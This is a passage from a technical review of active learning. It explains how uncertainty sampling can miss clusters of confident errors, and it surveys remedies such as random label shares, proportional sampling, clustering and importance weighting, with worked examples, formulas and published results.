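With these positions, the same thing happens from any starting sample that contains both labels but nothing from group 2. (If group 2 lay nearer the middle, step 3 might have found it by luck.)

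More labels do not help because they all come from group 3. The learner cannot detect the problem from the labels it has collected, since w makes no errors on them. Each − in group 3 even seems to confirm the mistake, because a threshold that classifies that input correctly must also give − to everything further left. A random sample of 400 labels would reveal the problem. About 20 would come from group 2 and 10 from the left half of group 3, so w would make about 20 errors and w* about 10. In statistical terms, random labelling is consistent here, meaning that it reaches the best classifier of its type given unlimited data, but uncertainty sampling is not.

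A larger starting sample makes this failure less likely. The probability that n random labels all miss group 2 is 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for 10 labels, 8% for 50 and 0.6% for 100. In general, about 3/s random labels give a 95% chance of including a group that makes up a share s of the data, so a group of 0.5% requires about 600 labels. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse in high dimension, where such a group could be in more places.

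### Asking wherever a surviving classifier disagrees

The learner missed group 2 because it relied on a single threshold. An older algorithm, CAL (named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner), uses the whole version space, the set of classifiers that fit every label so far. Inputs arrive one at a time in random order. If all classifiers in the version space agree on an input, CAL infers its label. Otherwise, CAL requests the label and discards the classifiers that got it wrong.

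In the example, the starting sample leaves every threshold between 0.8 and 9.4 in the version space. The threshold at 1.1 labels group 2 as + and the threshold at 5 labels it as −, so CAL requests the label of the first input that arrives from group 2. But CAL works only if some classifier labels every input correctly. Here, after one + from group 2 and one − from group 3, no threshold fits all the labels, so the version space is empty.

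The DHM algorithm (from Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni) avoids this by also keeping classifiers that have made a few more errors than the best one:

H_{t+1} = { h in H_t : err_t(h) ≤ err_t(h_t) + Δ_t }

H_t is the set of survivors after t inputs, err_t(h) is the share of those inputs that h gets wrong, and h_t is the survivor with the fewest errors. The allowance Δ_t accounts for chance variation in the sample. Dasgupta, in *Recent advances in active learning*, puts it at roughly √(d/t), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of classifier is. For thresholds, d is 1.

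With high probability, the best classifier, w*, is always among the survivors. DHM therefore stops requesting labels for group 2 only when every survivor agrees there with w*, which labels that group correctly. DHM can discard w, whose error is 2.5 points higher, only once the allowance falls below about 0.025. Ignoring constants, that takes 1,600 inputs, of which about 160 would lie in groups 2 and 3.

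DHM trains on the inferred labels as well as the bought ones, so its training set keeps the proportions of the pool. Some inferred labels are wrong, but all survivors agree with them. A wrong one therefore changes every survivor's error by the same amount and leaves their ranking as it was. (Random shares and reweighting, which the next section covers, deal with the bias in other ways.)

How many labels this saves depends on the disagreement coefficient, θ. Take all classifiers that differ from the best one, h*, on at most a share r of the inputs. Find the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree, and divide it by r. The coefficient is the largest value this ratio can take:

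θ = sup_{r>0} P[DIS(B(h*, r))] / r

Here B(h*, r) is that set of classifiers, and DIS is the region where they disagree. Thresholds within r of the best one can be separated from it by up to a share r of the inputs on either side, so they disagree on 2r of the inputs and θ is 2. For inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere and linear classifiers whose boundaries pass through its centre, θ is at most the square root of the number of dimensions.

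The next table gives the number of labels needed to come within ε of the best possible error, ν, leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Case | CAL or DHM | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Some classifier is perfect (ν = 0) | θ d log(1/ε) | d/ε |
| The best classifier has error ν | θ (d log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²) | d/ε + dν/ε² |

When ε is small compared with ν, the last term in each cell of the second row dominates, and their ratio is θν. For the four groups that is 2 × 0.025 = 0.05, so DHM would need about one twentieth as many labels. For some distributions, the number of labels needed by any active learner includes the dν²/ε² term, so the exponential saving in the first row does not extend to noisy data in general.

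The learner also saves fewer labels when the class of interest is rare. If the + inputs form an interval that holds a share s of the data, θ is at least 1/s, or 1,000 when one input in a thousand is +. Most of the extra labels are needed early, before the learner has located the interval, and afterwards θ behaves as if it were 4. Even a careful learner therefore has to find a rare group by something close to random search. In a simulation with ten-dimensional data and a best possible error of 5%, DHM needed 50 labels to reach an error that random labelling reached after about 500. However, the simulation used an ideal allowance that no real learner can compute, and the advantage appeared only once the error was down to about 8%.

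DHM is impractical for large networks. For each input, it trains one classifier with the label + and another with − to find out whether the surviving classifiers disagree about that input. A large network can usually fit either label, so the test would find disagreement nearly everywhere and DHM would request almost every label. The known formulas for Δ_t are loose, which also increases the number of requests. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers in high dimension, so engineers minimise a smoother loss instead. An ensemble is a practical substitute, but its members can all share an error, as with the white dogs.

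### Why a selected subset can beat all the data

The smoother loss helps explain why a classifier trained on a selected subset is sometimes more accurate than one trained on everything. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, start from the fact that training does not minimise errors directly. Logistic regression, for instance, minimises a sum to which every example contributes, including those far from the boundary. But when the boundary moves slightly, only the inputs lying on it change predicted label, and uncertainty sampling picks those inputs. Mussmann and Liang prove that, under some technical conditions and with a very large pool, each new label on average moves the classifier in a direction that lowers its true error rate.

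But the error rate can have several valleys, and a learner that only moves downhill stays in the valley where it starts. In the four-group example, the error is 5% at w, rises to 7.5% in the gap between groups 2 and 3, and falls to 2.5% at w*. Mussmann and Liang built a similar case from four clusters holding 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data, where each valley corresponds to misclassifying one cluster. Uncertainty sampling ended with an error of just over 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on which two labeled examples it started from. Logistic regression on randomly chosen data had an error of 18%, so uncertainty sampling could nearly halve the error or more than double it.

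Mussmann and Liang then ran 3,250 trials on 25 real datasets, with starting samples of 2 to 7,000 labels, and let each run continue until it stopped finding new examples. Selection ended with lower error than training on all the data on some datasets, but on most datasets its average error was higher for most starting sample sizes. Both the average error and its spread fell considerably as the starting sample grew. They cite Lewis and Gale's six news topics as an earlier case in which training on a subset worked better than training on all the data.

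Noise near the boundary can also make uncertainty sampling inconsistent, even when no group is missed. *Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning* (Penzel, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) studies a classifier that estimates the mean of each of two classes on a line and puts the boundary halfway between them. Each query is an input at the boundary, so adding it to either class pulls that class's mean towards the other. If the class already has n examples, the gap between the means shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/(2(n + 1)). As queries continue indefinitely, the gap shrinks to zero and the boundary converges. But if unlucky labels pull one mean past the true boundary, later estimates of the boundary can never get back to it, because they always lie between the two means.

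That can happen only if the classes overlap. In 10,000 simulated runs, uncertainty sampling beat random sampling when the classes were separate. When they overlapped, it was slightly better for the first few labels and worse afterwards. Penzel and colleagues see this result as a first step towards explaining uncertainty sampling's poor results with deep networks, whose last layer resembles logistic regression. Applying it to deep networks is a large extrapolation, because a classifier that averages its examples is unusually sensitive to a biased sample.

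### Missed clusters and unlearnable questions

Group 2 has a real counterpart in text classification. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen describe a "missed cluster effect", in which active learning can refine the boundary between relevant and irrelevant documents while missing entire clusters of relevant ones. The resulting classifier has low recall, meaning it finds only a small share of the relevant documents. The researchers propose sampling from a part of the collection that is rich in relevant documents.

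Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents are about energy policy, and 300 of these are about solar power and share few words with the rest. If the starting sample contains only articles on oil and gas, the classifier may classify the solar ones as irrelevant with high confidence and never select them for labeling. Its recall is then at most 70%, but its accuracy is still 99.7% if it makes no other errors.

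The same researchers (Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, 2006) had earlier examined, in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*, whether a team can tell when this has happened. They looked for ways to reduce the bias and to identify correctly which classes a classifier has learned. They give evidence that no general and efficient method does both, though they also describe situations in which active learning succeeds anyway. This supports the fourth premise of the argument against uncertainty-directed curricula, that checks on the selected data do not reveal the confident errors.

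Selection can also fail by using the labeling budget on inputs that the model cannot learn. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight selection methods with five models on four datasets of questions about images. None was reliably better than random selection, and some were worse. This held for starting samples from 5% to 50% of the pool.

To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the entire pool and recorded its confidence in the right answer to each question as training went on. For 25–30% of the questions, that confidence stayed low throughout. They read 100 of these questions from each of the two large datasets, and all of them fell into recognisable groups. Some asked about text in the image or required outside knowledge, and others had several possible answers, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds many things. A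 model's confidence on such questions stays low even after it has been trained on their answers, so an uncertainty signal keeps ranking them high. When they removed half of the pool, mostly these questions, active learning needed two to three times fewer labels than random selection.

This is strong evidence about the cause, but a team could not use the same filter, because building it required labels for the whole pool. Which questions are unlearnable also depends on the model, since a network that can read would learn from the questions about text. The experiment is little evidence about blind spots, because the models had high uncertainty on the questions that used up the labels, and the main harm was a wasted labeling budget. On one of the large datasets there was also little to gain, because doubling the labels from half the pool to all of it raised accuracy by only 2%.

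### Few labels and many dimensions

Uncertainty sampling often does worst when labels are scarcest. The usual explanation, known as the cold start problem, is that a model trained on a handful of examples cannot estimate its own uncertainty reliably. In *Active Learning on a Budget*, Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. They trained one network on all the labels, then used its uncertainty to choose examples for a new network that started with ten labels and received ten more per round. The new network did even worse than when its own unreliable uncertainty was used to choose the examples. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that an unreliable signal makes the selection more random, which works better at this stage.

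Their explanation is that early labels are worth more on typical inputs. Imagine an easy region with 80% of the data and a hard region with 20%, where a label in the hard region teaches only a tenth as much. If the error in the easy region falls as e^(−m) with m labels there, the error in the hard region falls as e^(−0.1m). Starting from m labels split in proportion to the data, moving a little of the budget to the easy region lowers the total error as long as

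0.8 · e^(−0.8m) > 0.02 · e^(−0.02m)

which holds up to m ≈ 4.7. Beyond that the easy region is nearly learned, and the hard region deserves more than its share. The switch comes so soon because this error curve falls so fast. In a complex task the early phase may last for a large number of labels, and Hacohen and colleagues leave open how to predict its length.

In one set of experiments with one to ten labels per class in each round, all the established selection methods tested did about as well as random selection or worse. A method that picks typical examples from different clusters did much better. In *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), a rule that picks the least typical example each time beat random selection when labels were plentiful, though other methods did better.

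With many features and few labels, choosing examples near the decision boundary can fail even if the data have no noise and the learner already knows where the best boundary lies. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, proved this for logistic regression. Suppose only one feature determines the label. Near the boundary, that feature is close to zero by definition, while the irrelevant features are as large as anywhere else. A classifier trained on these examples gives the irrelevant features too much weight.

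The effect can be strong in a simpler classifier that averages its examples after flipping the sign of the negative ones. With 1,000 features and 100 labels, the total weight on irrelevant features is about √(999/100), or 3.2. The weight on the informative feature is the average distance of the examples from the boundary. If that average is 2, the classifier misclassifies about 10% of new inputs at distance 2. If the 100 examples all lie close to the boundary, at an average distance of 0.1, it misclassifies 47% of the same inputs, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

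Țifrea and colleagues found the same failure with logistic regression on 20 real datasets from fields such as finance, chemistry and medical imaging. Random starting labels and wider separation between the classes each narrowed the gap. Unlike the missed group, this failure goes away with more labels. Once labels far outnumbered features, selection near the boundary needed many fewer labels than random selection.

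### Large budgets and deep text classifiers

In *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*, Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019) make the best case that the bias is harmless. They ran 2,304 experiments on eight text datasets of 120,000 to 3.6 million examples. Most used FastText.zip, a small and fast neural classifier, with entropy as the uncertainty signal. They judged the selected examples by comparing them with the support vectors of a support vector machine trained on all the data. Support vectors are the training examples that determine the machine's boundary, and removing all the others would leave the boundary unchanged.

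| Dataset | Share of support vectors among the selected examples | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 86% | 10% |
| Sogou News | 71% | 9% |
| Yelp reviews (two classes) | 57% | 10% |
| AG News | 45% | 21% |

The selected examples were thus biased towards those that matter most for the boundary. They also depended little on the starting sample. On Sogou News, runs from different starting samples shared 78% of their selected examples. Even runs from the same starting sample shared only 81%, because training involves some randomness. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, was much less stable. On one set of Yelp reviews, its runs from different starting samples shared only 14% of their selections. An ensemble of five networks chose nearly the same examples as a single network.

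The selected examples were also useful to a different model. ULMFiT, a larger network, reached 99.2% accuracy on DBPedia when trained on a selected tenth of the data, the same as when trained on all of it. On AG News, it reached 93.7% with a selected fifth of the data and 95.0% with the full set.

Between 14% and 55% of the support vectors were not among the selected examples. In a support vector machine that allows some training errors, every misclassified training example is also a support vector, so the missing ones could include confident errors. Overlap and average accuracy cannot show whether the missing support vectors formed clusters.

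### What decides the outcome

No selection method is best for all data. Penzel and colleagues cite Dasgupta's proof that random selection is the best strategy for some data. The experiments above differ in several conditions that help predict whether another method will beat random selection in a new project.

Prabhu and colleagues added between 600 and 15,000 labels in each of up to 39 rounds, whereas Mussmann and Liang's worst runs began with two labels. A large starting sample usually includes every sizable group, and a large budget gets a learner past the phase in which typical examples are more useful. With a few dozen labels, random or typical examples are the safer choice.

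Whether group 2 stays hidden also depends on the structure of the data. The starting sample has to miss the group, and the group has to lie where the model is confident but wrong. Prabhu and colleagues' datasets have classes of equal size, and their experiments assume that no new kinds of input appear during the process. Searching for rare documents is a much harder test, although it is also where Lewis and Gale saved the most labels. Both can be true because a learner that has found one cluster of a rare topic can learn that cluster from few labels and still miss another.

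A more flexible model solves only part of the problem. A neural network could label both group 2 as + and the left half of group 3 as −, while a threshold can do only one of these. But group 2 lies right beside group 1, whose labels are all −, so a network trained without any labels from group 2 would probably mislabel it as −, with as much confidence as the threshold.

Finally, most of the favourable results are averages over a test set, and an average hides errors on a small group. In the energy example, finding all 300 solar articles would raise accuracy by 0.3 points and recall by 30 points. A team that reports only accuracy could easily conclude that selection did no harm or did not matter.

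### Whether pretraining shrinks the problem

Most text and image classifiers now start from a pretrained network, which has learned general features from a large amount of unlabelled data. Pretraining could reduce the problem of missed clusters. A network that already represents shapes is less likely to separate dogs from cats by colour alone, and a label for one solar article may carry over to others that use different words.

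The main measured effect of pretraining is to reduce the benefit of selecting examples. In their 2026 work on hostile comments, Hakimi and colleagues also tested active learning with four pretrained language networks. Each run began with 30 labels and added 50 in each of ten rounds. None of the four selection methods reliably beat random sampling. The table gives the final macro-F1 for selection by entropy and for random selection. Macro-F1 is the average over both classes of a score that combines precision and recall.

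| Network | Labels from people: entropy / random | GPT-5.2 labels: entropy / random | Qwen3.5 labels: entropy / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.714 / 0.695 | 0.713 / 0.713 | 0.662 / 0.671 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.703 / 0.677 | 0.714 / 0.699 | 0.691 / 0.665 |
| gbert-base | 0.706 / 0.690 | 0.720 / 0.701 | 0.678 / 0.672 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.704 / 0.702 | 0.677 / 0.703 | 0.660 / 0.662 |

Entropy was ahead in 8 of the 12 comparisons, including all four with labels from people. It had the best average score over training in 11 of the 12. A small benefit is therefore likely, but one far smaller than the ratios of Lewis and Gale.

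The pool may be part of the reason. A language model had already cut 277,902 comments to the 25,974 that concerned immigration, and Hakimi and colleagues then raised the share of hostile comments among the comments they gave to people. This removed much of the rarity that makes selection worthwhile. The filter is also a selection rule, since a comment it wrongly discards never reaches the curriculum. Hakimi and colleagues checked 500 discarded comments with GPT-5.2, which found none about immigration, but they note that a check by people would be stronger.

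Earlier experiments also suggest that pretraining does not make uncertainty sampling work well when labels are few. Hacohen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features from pretrained image networks, and their method based on typical examples still performed best by a large margin. When Karamcheti and colleagues tested LXMERT, a model pretrained on images and text, on questions about sports photos, the selection methods did worse than random selection. Penzel and colleagues mention a study that combined pretraining, learning from unlabelled data and active learning. It found only a marginal benefit from active learning, and its researchers suspected that the other two techniques had already captured most of the gain.

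These experiments all compare average scores, so they don't show whether pretrained models miss fewer clusters. Pretraining may well help, but teams have no measured reduction in missed clusters to rely on.

GPT-5.2 labelled the entire filtered pool in Hakimi and colleagues' study for $28, while 530 human labels cost $44. ModernGBERT scored 0.771 after training on GPT-5.2's labels and 0.703 after active learning with the human labels. The difference was much smaller for german-bert, which scored 0.718 and 0.714. A team that can afford to label the whole pool avoids selection bias within it, but its labels will include any mistakes the labelling model makes consistently.

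## Correcting the bias with random shares, diversity and weights

A team that cannot label the whole pool can reduce sampling bias in two ways. It can change the selection rule so that some labels go to inputs the model is confident about, or it can weight each label to correct for how likely the rule was to select that input. Changing the rule leaves fewer labels for inputs the model is uncertain about. Weighting makes estimates noisier and still requires some labels from inputs the model is confident about.

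In the invented pool of 10,000 inputs, the model is unsure about 1,000 and gets 400 of them wrong. It is confident about the other 9,000 and gets 200 of them wrong. The table shows what labeling 1,000 inputs reveals on average under different rules. The two entropy rows assume that there are two classes and that the model's confidence matches its accuracy in each group.

| Selection rule | Labels on confident inputs | Confident errors found | Unsure errors found |
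|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain first | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| The same, with a 5% random share | 45 | 1 | 382 |
| One random label for each focused one | 450 | 10 | 220 |
| In proportion to entropy | 588 | 13 | 165 |
| In proportion to entropy squared | 184 | 4 | 326 |
| All random | 900 | 20 | 40 |

Under every rule, the team must forgo finding many unsure errors to find one confident error. This can still be worthwhile if the confident errors form a cluster, because finding one misclassified white dog, for example, may lead the team to the others.

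### Random shares and background queries

The simplest remedy is to reserve a fixed share ε of every batch for random inputs. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, describe it as a wrapper for any selection rule. The wrapper draws an input at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one the rule recommends.

Jethava (2019), in *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning*, tested a 5% random share on 22 datasets. Each run began with 100 labels, split equally between the majority and minority classes, and added 30 labels in each of 30 rounds. Compared with pure uncertainty sampling, the random share raised final accuracy on 18 datasets and lowered it on two, by at most 0.03 points. It did little harm, but it didn't always help much. On the covtype dataset, accuracy was 55.4% without the random share, 59.8% with it and 69.5% when all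 labels were chosen at random. A 5% share of the 900 added labels is only 45, too few to find a small group reliably.

Dasgupta and Freund use half the query budget for random "background" queries. Their algorithm estimates the majority label in many overlapping neighbourhoods. Each estimate takes roughly 1/γ² labels, where γ is the smallest lean towards one label that the algorithm is meant to detect. Focused queries go to inputs that lie in both a mostly positive neighbourhood and a mostly negative one, so only a background query can reveal a small negative pocket inside a positive neighbourhood. To save labels, the algorithm gives each input a random number at the start and makes both kinds of query in the order of these numbers. A label obtained for one neighbourhood can then also serve as a random draw from another that contains the same input.

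If the team keeps the background labels separate, it can also use them, without weights, to maintain a running estimate of the error rate on confident inputs. This estimate can mislead when there are few labels. Twenty random labels with no errors are still compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

### Sampling in proportion to uncertainty

Jethava proposes giving every input a chance of selection proportional to its entropy u. The program draws a random number a between 0 and 1 for each input, computes a^(1/u), and sends the inputs with the largest results for labelling. The method needs only one pass through the data and no clustering.

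With two classes, an input at 99.9% confidence has an entropy of 0.011 bits, so the rule picks it 88 times less often than one at 50%. Jethava therefore smooths the predictions first, which puts a floor on each input's chance of selection. If a 50/50 prediction makes up 5% of every smoothed prediction, no entropy falls below 0.17 bits, and no input is more than about six times as likely to be picked as another.

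On covtype this method reached 69.4%, practically the same as random labelling. It did worse than pure uncertainty sampling on 13 of the 22 datasets, by at most one point, and better on the other nine, by up to 14 points. Jethava also proves that the method will eventually draw an input from any sizable pocket of confident errors. The claim that this repairs the pocket depends on the stronger assumption that one label is enough to correct all of it.

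Proportional sampling is closer to random sampling than it sounds. In the invented pool, 588 of 1,000 labels go to confident inputs, because they outnumber uncertain ones nine to one. Raising the entropy to a higher power moves the rule towards pure uncertainty sampling, and squaring it cuts that number to 184. Since the split depends on the make-up of the pool, a team should count how many labels go to confident inputs.

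Some "soft" rules still give confident inputs almost no chance of being selected. *Improving Uncertainty Sampling with Bell Curve Weight Function* (Chong, Ohsaki and Goi, 2023) weights inputs by a bell curve centred on a probability of 0.5, which is meant to favour doubtful inputs without neglecting the others. This method did better than both uncertainty sampling and random sampling on most of the paper's simulated datasets. But at the setting used, the weight is proportional to (p(1 − p))⁹, so an input at 98% confidence has a weight about ten billion times smaller than one at 50% and would not be selected under any realistic budget.

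### Spreading labels over clusters

Other methods choose inputs by their position in the input space rather than by how uncertain the model is about them. Core-set selection looks for a small set of inputs that covers the pool, so that every input has a labelled one nearby. According to *Active Learning with Importance Sampling* (2019), it takes far more computation than random draws with unequal probabilities. Hierarchical sampling, which Dasgupta and Freund describe as an earlier approach, arranges the pool in a tree of clusters and sub-clusters, then uses labels to find a level of detail at which nearly every cluster contains a single class.

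Clusters help most when the confident errors fall in the same cluster. If the 200 errors made up one of 50 clusters, labelling one example per cluster would find one of them within 50 labels, however small their share of the pool. If they were spread evenly over all the clusters, the method would find them no faster than random labelling. The result also depends on the features used for clustering, because clustering by colour groups white dogs with white cats, just as the classifier does.

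Noise causes a more visible failure. When labels are partly random, a cluster still looks mixed after many splits, so hierarchical sampling keeps requesting labels for its points. Dasgupta and Freund consider the method poorly suited to such data.

*Skewed Selective Acquisition* (Flesher-Clark, 2022), a thesis, compared uncertainty sampling with hierarchical sampling and two other methods meant to reduce bias, using 15 two-class datasets. The three bias-reducing methods all worked, but uncertainty sampling generally produced better classifiers, with hierarchical sampling only marginally behind. Flesher-Clark still recommends methods such as hierarchical sampling where bias would be unfair or would make the classifier shortsighted. The thesis measured bias by the proportions of the two classes, but a labelled set can have the right proportions and still miss a whole cluster within each class.

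### Deriving the importance weight

Let p(x) be the share of input x in the data on which the team will judge the model, q(x) the probability that the next label goes to x, and L(x) the loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The true error rate is r = Σ p(x)L(x). The importance weight is the true probability divided by the selection probability, p(x)/q(x). The expected weighted loss of a selected input is

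Σ_{q>0} q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · L(x) = Σ_{q>0} p(x)L(x) = r − Σ_{q=0} p(x)L(x)

The selection probabilities cancel in the weighted estimate, so inputs that the rule rarely picks still count for as much as they should. But the estimate leaves out the loss on inputs that the rule can never pick. If the rule can pick only the 1,000 unsure inputs, the estimate centres on 4% instead of 6%, however many labels the team buys. Giving every input a positive probability of selection removes this shortfall. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that each input's selection probability is known from the procedure, so the team doesn't have to guess the weights.

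Suppose 20 of the 1,000 labels go to random inputs among the 9,000 the model is confident about. These inputs make up 90% of the pool but receive 2% of the labels, so each of the 20 labels has a weight of 0.90/0.02 = 45. A label on an input the model is unsure about has a weight of 0.10/0.98, or about 0.1.

| Errors among the 20 labels | Probability | Estimated contribution to the error rate |
|---|---|---|
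| 0 | 64% | 0% |
| 1 | 29% | 4.5% |
| 2 or more | 7% | 9% or more |

The estimate is unbiased because it averages 2%, the true contribution, over many runs. But no single run can produce that number, and the estimate is too noisy to act on.

The noise follows from a formula in Ma and Candès (2026), *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*:

V = (1/N²) Σ [(1 − π_i)/π_i] · R_i²

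Here N is the size of the pool, π_i is the probability that input i gets a label, and R_i is the model's error on it. For 200 errors, each with a 1/450 probability of getting a label, V is 449 × 200/10⁸, or about 0.0009, which gives a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 63 labels chosen purely at random would estimate the total error rate equally well. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) warn in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that the variance can become very large where the selection probability is small and the actual error is large, as in a blind spot.

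The usual standard error does not reveal this problem, because a team has to calculate it from the errors it found. In the 64% of runs in which the team finds no error among the confident inputs, it would estimate a total error rate of about 4.0%, with a standard error of 0.03 points, when the true rate is 6%. The largest weight is a better warning sign. If one more error among the confident inputs would move the estimate by 4.5 points, the estimate cannot settle any question that depends on a smaller difference.

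### Training on weighted examples

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) built these weights into the training loop. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner does the following for each.

1. Set a probability p_t of buying the label, based on the input and all the labels so far.
2. Buy the label with that probability.
3. If it bought the label, store the example with weight 1/p_t.
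4. Train on the weighted examples.

An input with a 10% chance of being labeled thus counts as ten inputs when it is labeled. If the labeling probability p_t never falls below a floor p_min, the learner converges to the best classifier of its type, which plain uncertainty sampling can miss. The proof allows the learner to use up to 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary learning, or 200 times as many with a floor of 0.1, so the theorem guarantees convergence but does not predict any savings in labels. Ordinary error bounds do not apply because each selection depends on earlier labels. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives bounds for this setting.

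A second version needs no floor. Like DHM, it keeps every classifier that could still be the best, and sets p_t to the largest difference between their losses on the input. When they all have the same loss, p_t is zero, and their ranking stays correct for the same reason as in DHM. Beygelzimer and colleagues' practical version replaces these classifiers with ten decision trees, which could all make the same error, and adds a floor of 0.1.

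The practical version used between 40% and 82% of the labels on five standard datasets. Its error rate ranged from 3.1 points lower to 0.8 points higher than that of training on all the labels. This reduction in labels is far smaller than Lewis and Gale's best result, though the tasks also differed.

Most teams choose from a fixed pool and never label the same input twice. Simple weights are then no longer unbiased, because each selection changes what is left to pick. Farquhar and colleagues derived a correction for this case. If the team labels M of N inputs, and the m-th pick had probability q_m, its weight is

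v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1]

All weights equal 1 if selection is random or if the team labels the whole pool. In the worked example, if each draw has a 2% chance of selecting a confident input, the weight of such an input rises from 40.6 at the first draw to 49.9 at the last.

### When removing the bias makes a network worse

Farquhar and colleagues then trained models with and without these weights. In linear regression, the weights reduced the error on new data. In a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, the weights slightly reduced test accuracy, even though they had made estimates of the error rate unbiased and less noisy. In other versions of the experiment, results with the weights were similar or slightly worse.

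Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. The selected examples are harder than average, which makes the unweighted training loss too high. The two biases partly cancel, so removing one leaves the other uncorrected. A straight line can hardly overfit, so in linear regression the overfitting bias was small and the correction helped.

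This is a good reason not to weight a deep network's training loss by default. It is weaker evidence about blind spots, because the comparison used average loss and accuracy, which can hide them. When a team is only evaluating a finished model, there is no overfitting to offset, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights.

### Why weights fade in large networks

Weights may also have no lasting effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photos, with one class counting up to 256 times as much as the other. At first the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled "dog", but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of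 networks that differed only in their random seeds.

A network that classifies every training example correctly does not have to trade one error against another, so there is no trade-off for the weights to change. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple argument for linear classifiers. A weight of 45 is equivalent to 45 copies of the same example. With the usual loss, long training leads to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, and copies do not move it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) supplies the underlying theory and extends it to some neural networks.

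The cause is the shape of the loss. Let z be an example's margin, which measures how strongly the score favours the right class. For large margins the usual loss is about e^(−z), and a weight of 45 turns it into 45e^(−z) = e^(−(z − 3.8)). The weight acts like a fixed reduction of 3.8 in the margin, which matters less as the margins grow during training. With a loss of 1/z, a weight of 45 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 45, and this effect does not fade as the margins grow. Wang and colleagues used losses of this second type and gained up to 9% in test accuracy over the usual loss with weights. In their theoretical case the best weights were the cubes of the standard ones, so the best weight for a class ten times rarer was about 1,000.

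Weights can still help if training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network began to tell the two rare digits apart only at about step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. Their simplified model of the network eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights. Teams often stop early when they adapt language models. Byrd and Lipton note that BERT, an early language model, is usually adapted in three or four passes over the data, while the effect of extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle.

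According to Byrd and Lipton, penalising large parameters also preserves some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduces the finding that this effect fades, using the same set of photos. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies a case where weights should matter more, when engineers retrain only a network's last layer and have more examples than parameters.

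Removing examples from one class, by contrast, clearly changed the predictions of Byrd and Lipton's networks. This suggests that, for a curriculum, which inputs get labels matters more than how much each label counts. Large weights can even do harm while they still affect the model. In 64% of runs in the worked example, all 20 labels on confident inputs agree with the model, and counting each one 45 times pushes it further towards the answers it already gives.

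### Setting the selection floor

Li and colleagues use data to choose the mix of random and uncertainty-based selection. They label a first batch, fit a model that predicts the size of the error on each input, and pick the mix with the lowest estimated variance. They also allow for mistakes in these predictions, which moves the mix towards random sampling when the first batch is small. On survey data about approval of a US presidential candidate's messaging, pure uncertainty-based selection was sometimes less precise than random sampling, but the mix was never worse than either. Ma and Candès instead learn a flexible curve from uncertainty to selection probability. Their method improved precision even with a poor breast-cancer classifier that recognised only 8 of 101 cases of one subtype.

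Both methods are designed for precise estimates rather than better training. If the first batch misses a cluster, it gives no reason to look for it. To combine the two probabilities, Li and colleagues recommend a geometric mix, which multiplies powers of them, because it worked best in their tests. But with this mix, an input whose original probability is zero stays at zero. A linear mix, which adds the two probabilities in fixed shares, guarantees a minimum probability.

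A team can also set the floor from the size of the smallest cluster it wants to reach. As with the starting sample, a team needs about 3/s random labels for a 95% chance of including a group that makes up a share s of the inputs. For a cluster of c inputs among C confident ones, that is about 3C/c labels, so the floor, which is each confident input's probability of getting a label at some point in the run, is about 3/c. For the invented pool and a budget of 1,000, this gives the following choices.

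| Smallest cluster to reach | Floor | Labels on confident inputs | Labels left for unsure inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 inputs | 1.5% | 135 | 865 |
| 100 inputs | 3% | 270 | 730 |
| 50 inputs | 6% | 540 | 460 |
| 27 inputs | 11% | 1,000 | 0 |

A single error may look like a labelling mistake or an oddity, so it helps to have several labels from the cluster. A 95% chance of at least five requires a floor of about 9/c, or roughly 410 labels for the cluster of 200. Estimating the size of the blind spot also takes more labels than finding it. With 135 labels on confident inputs, the estimate of its contribution still has a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, against a true value of 2%.

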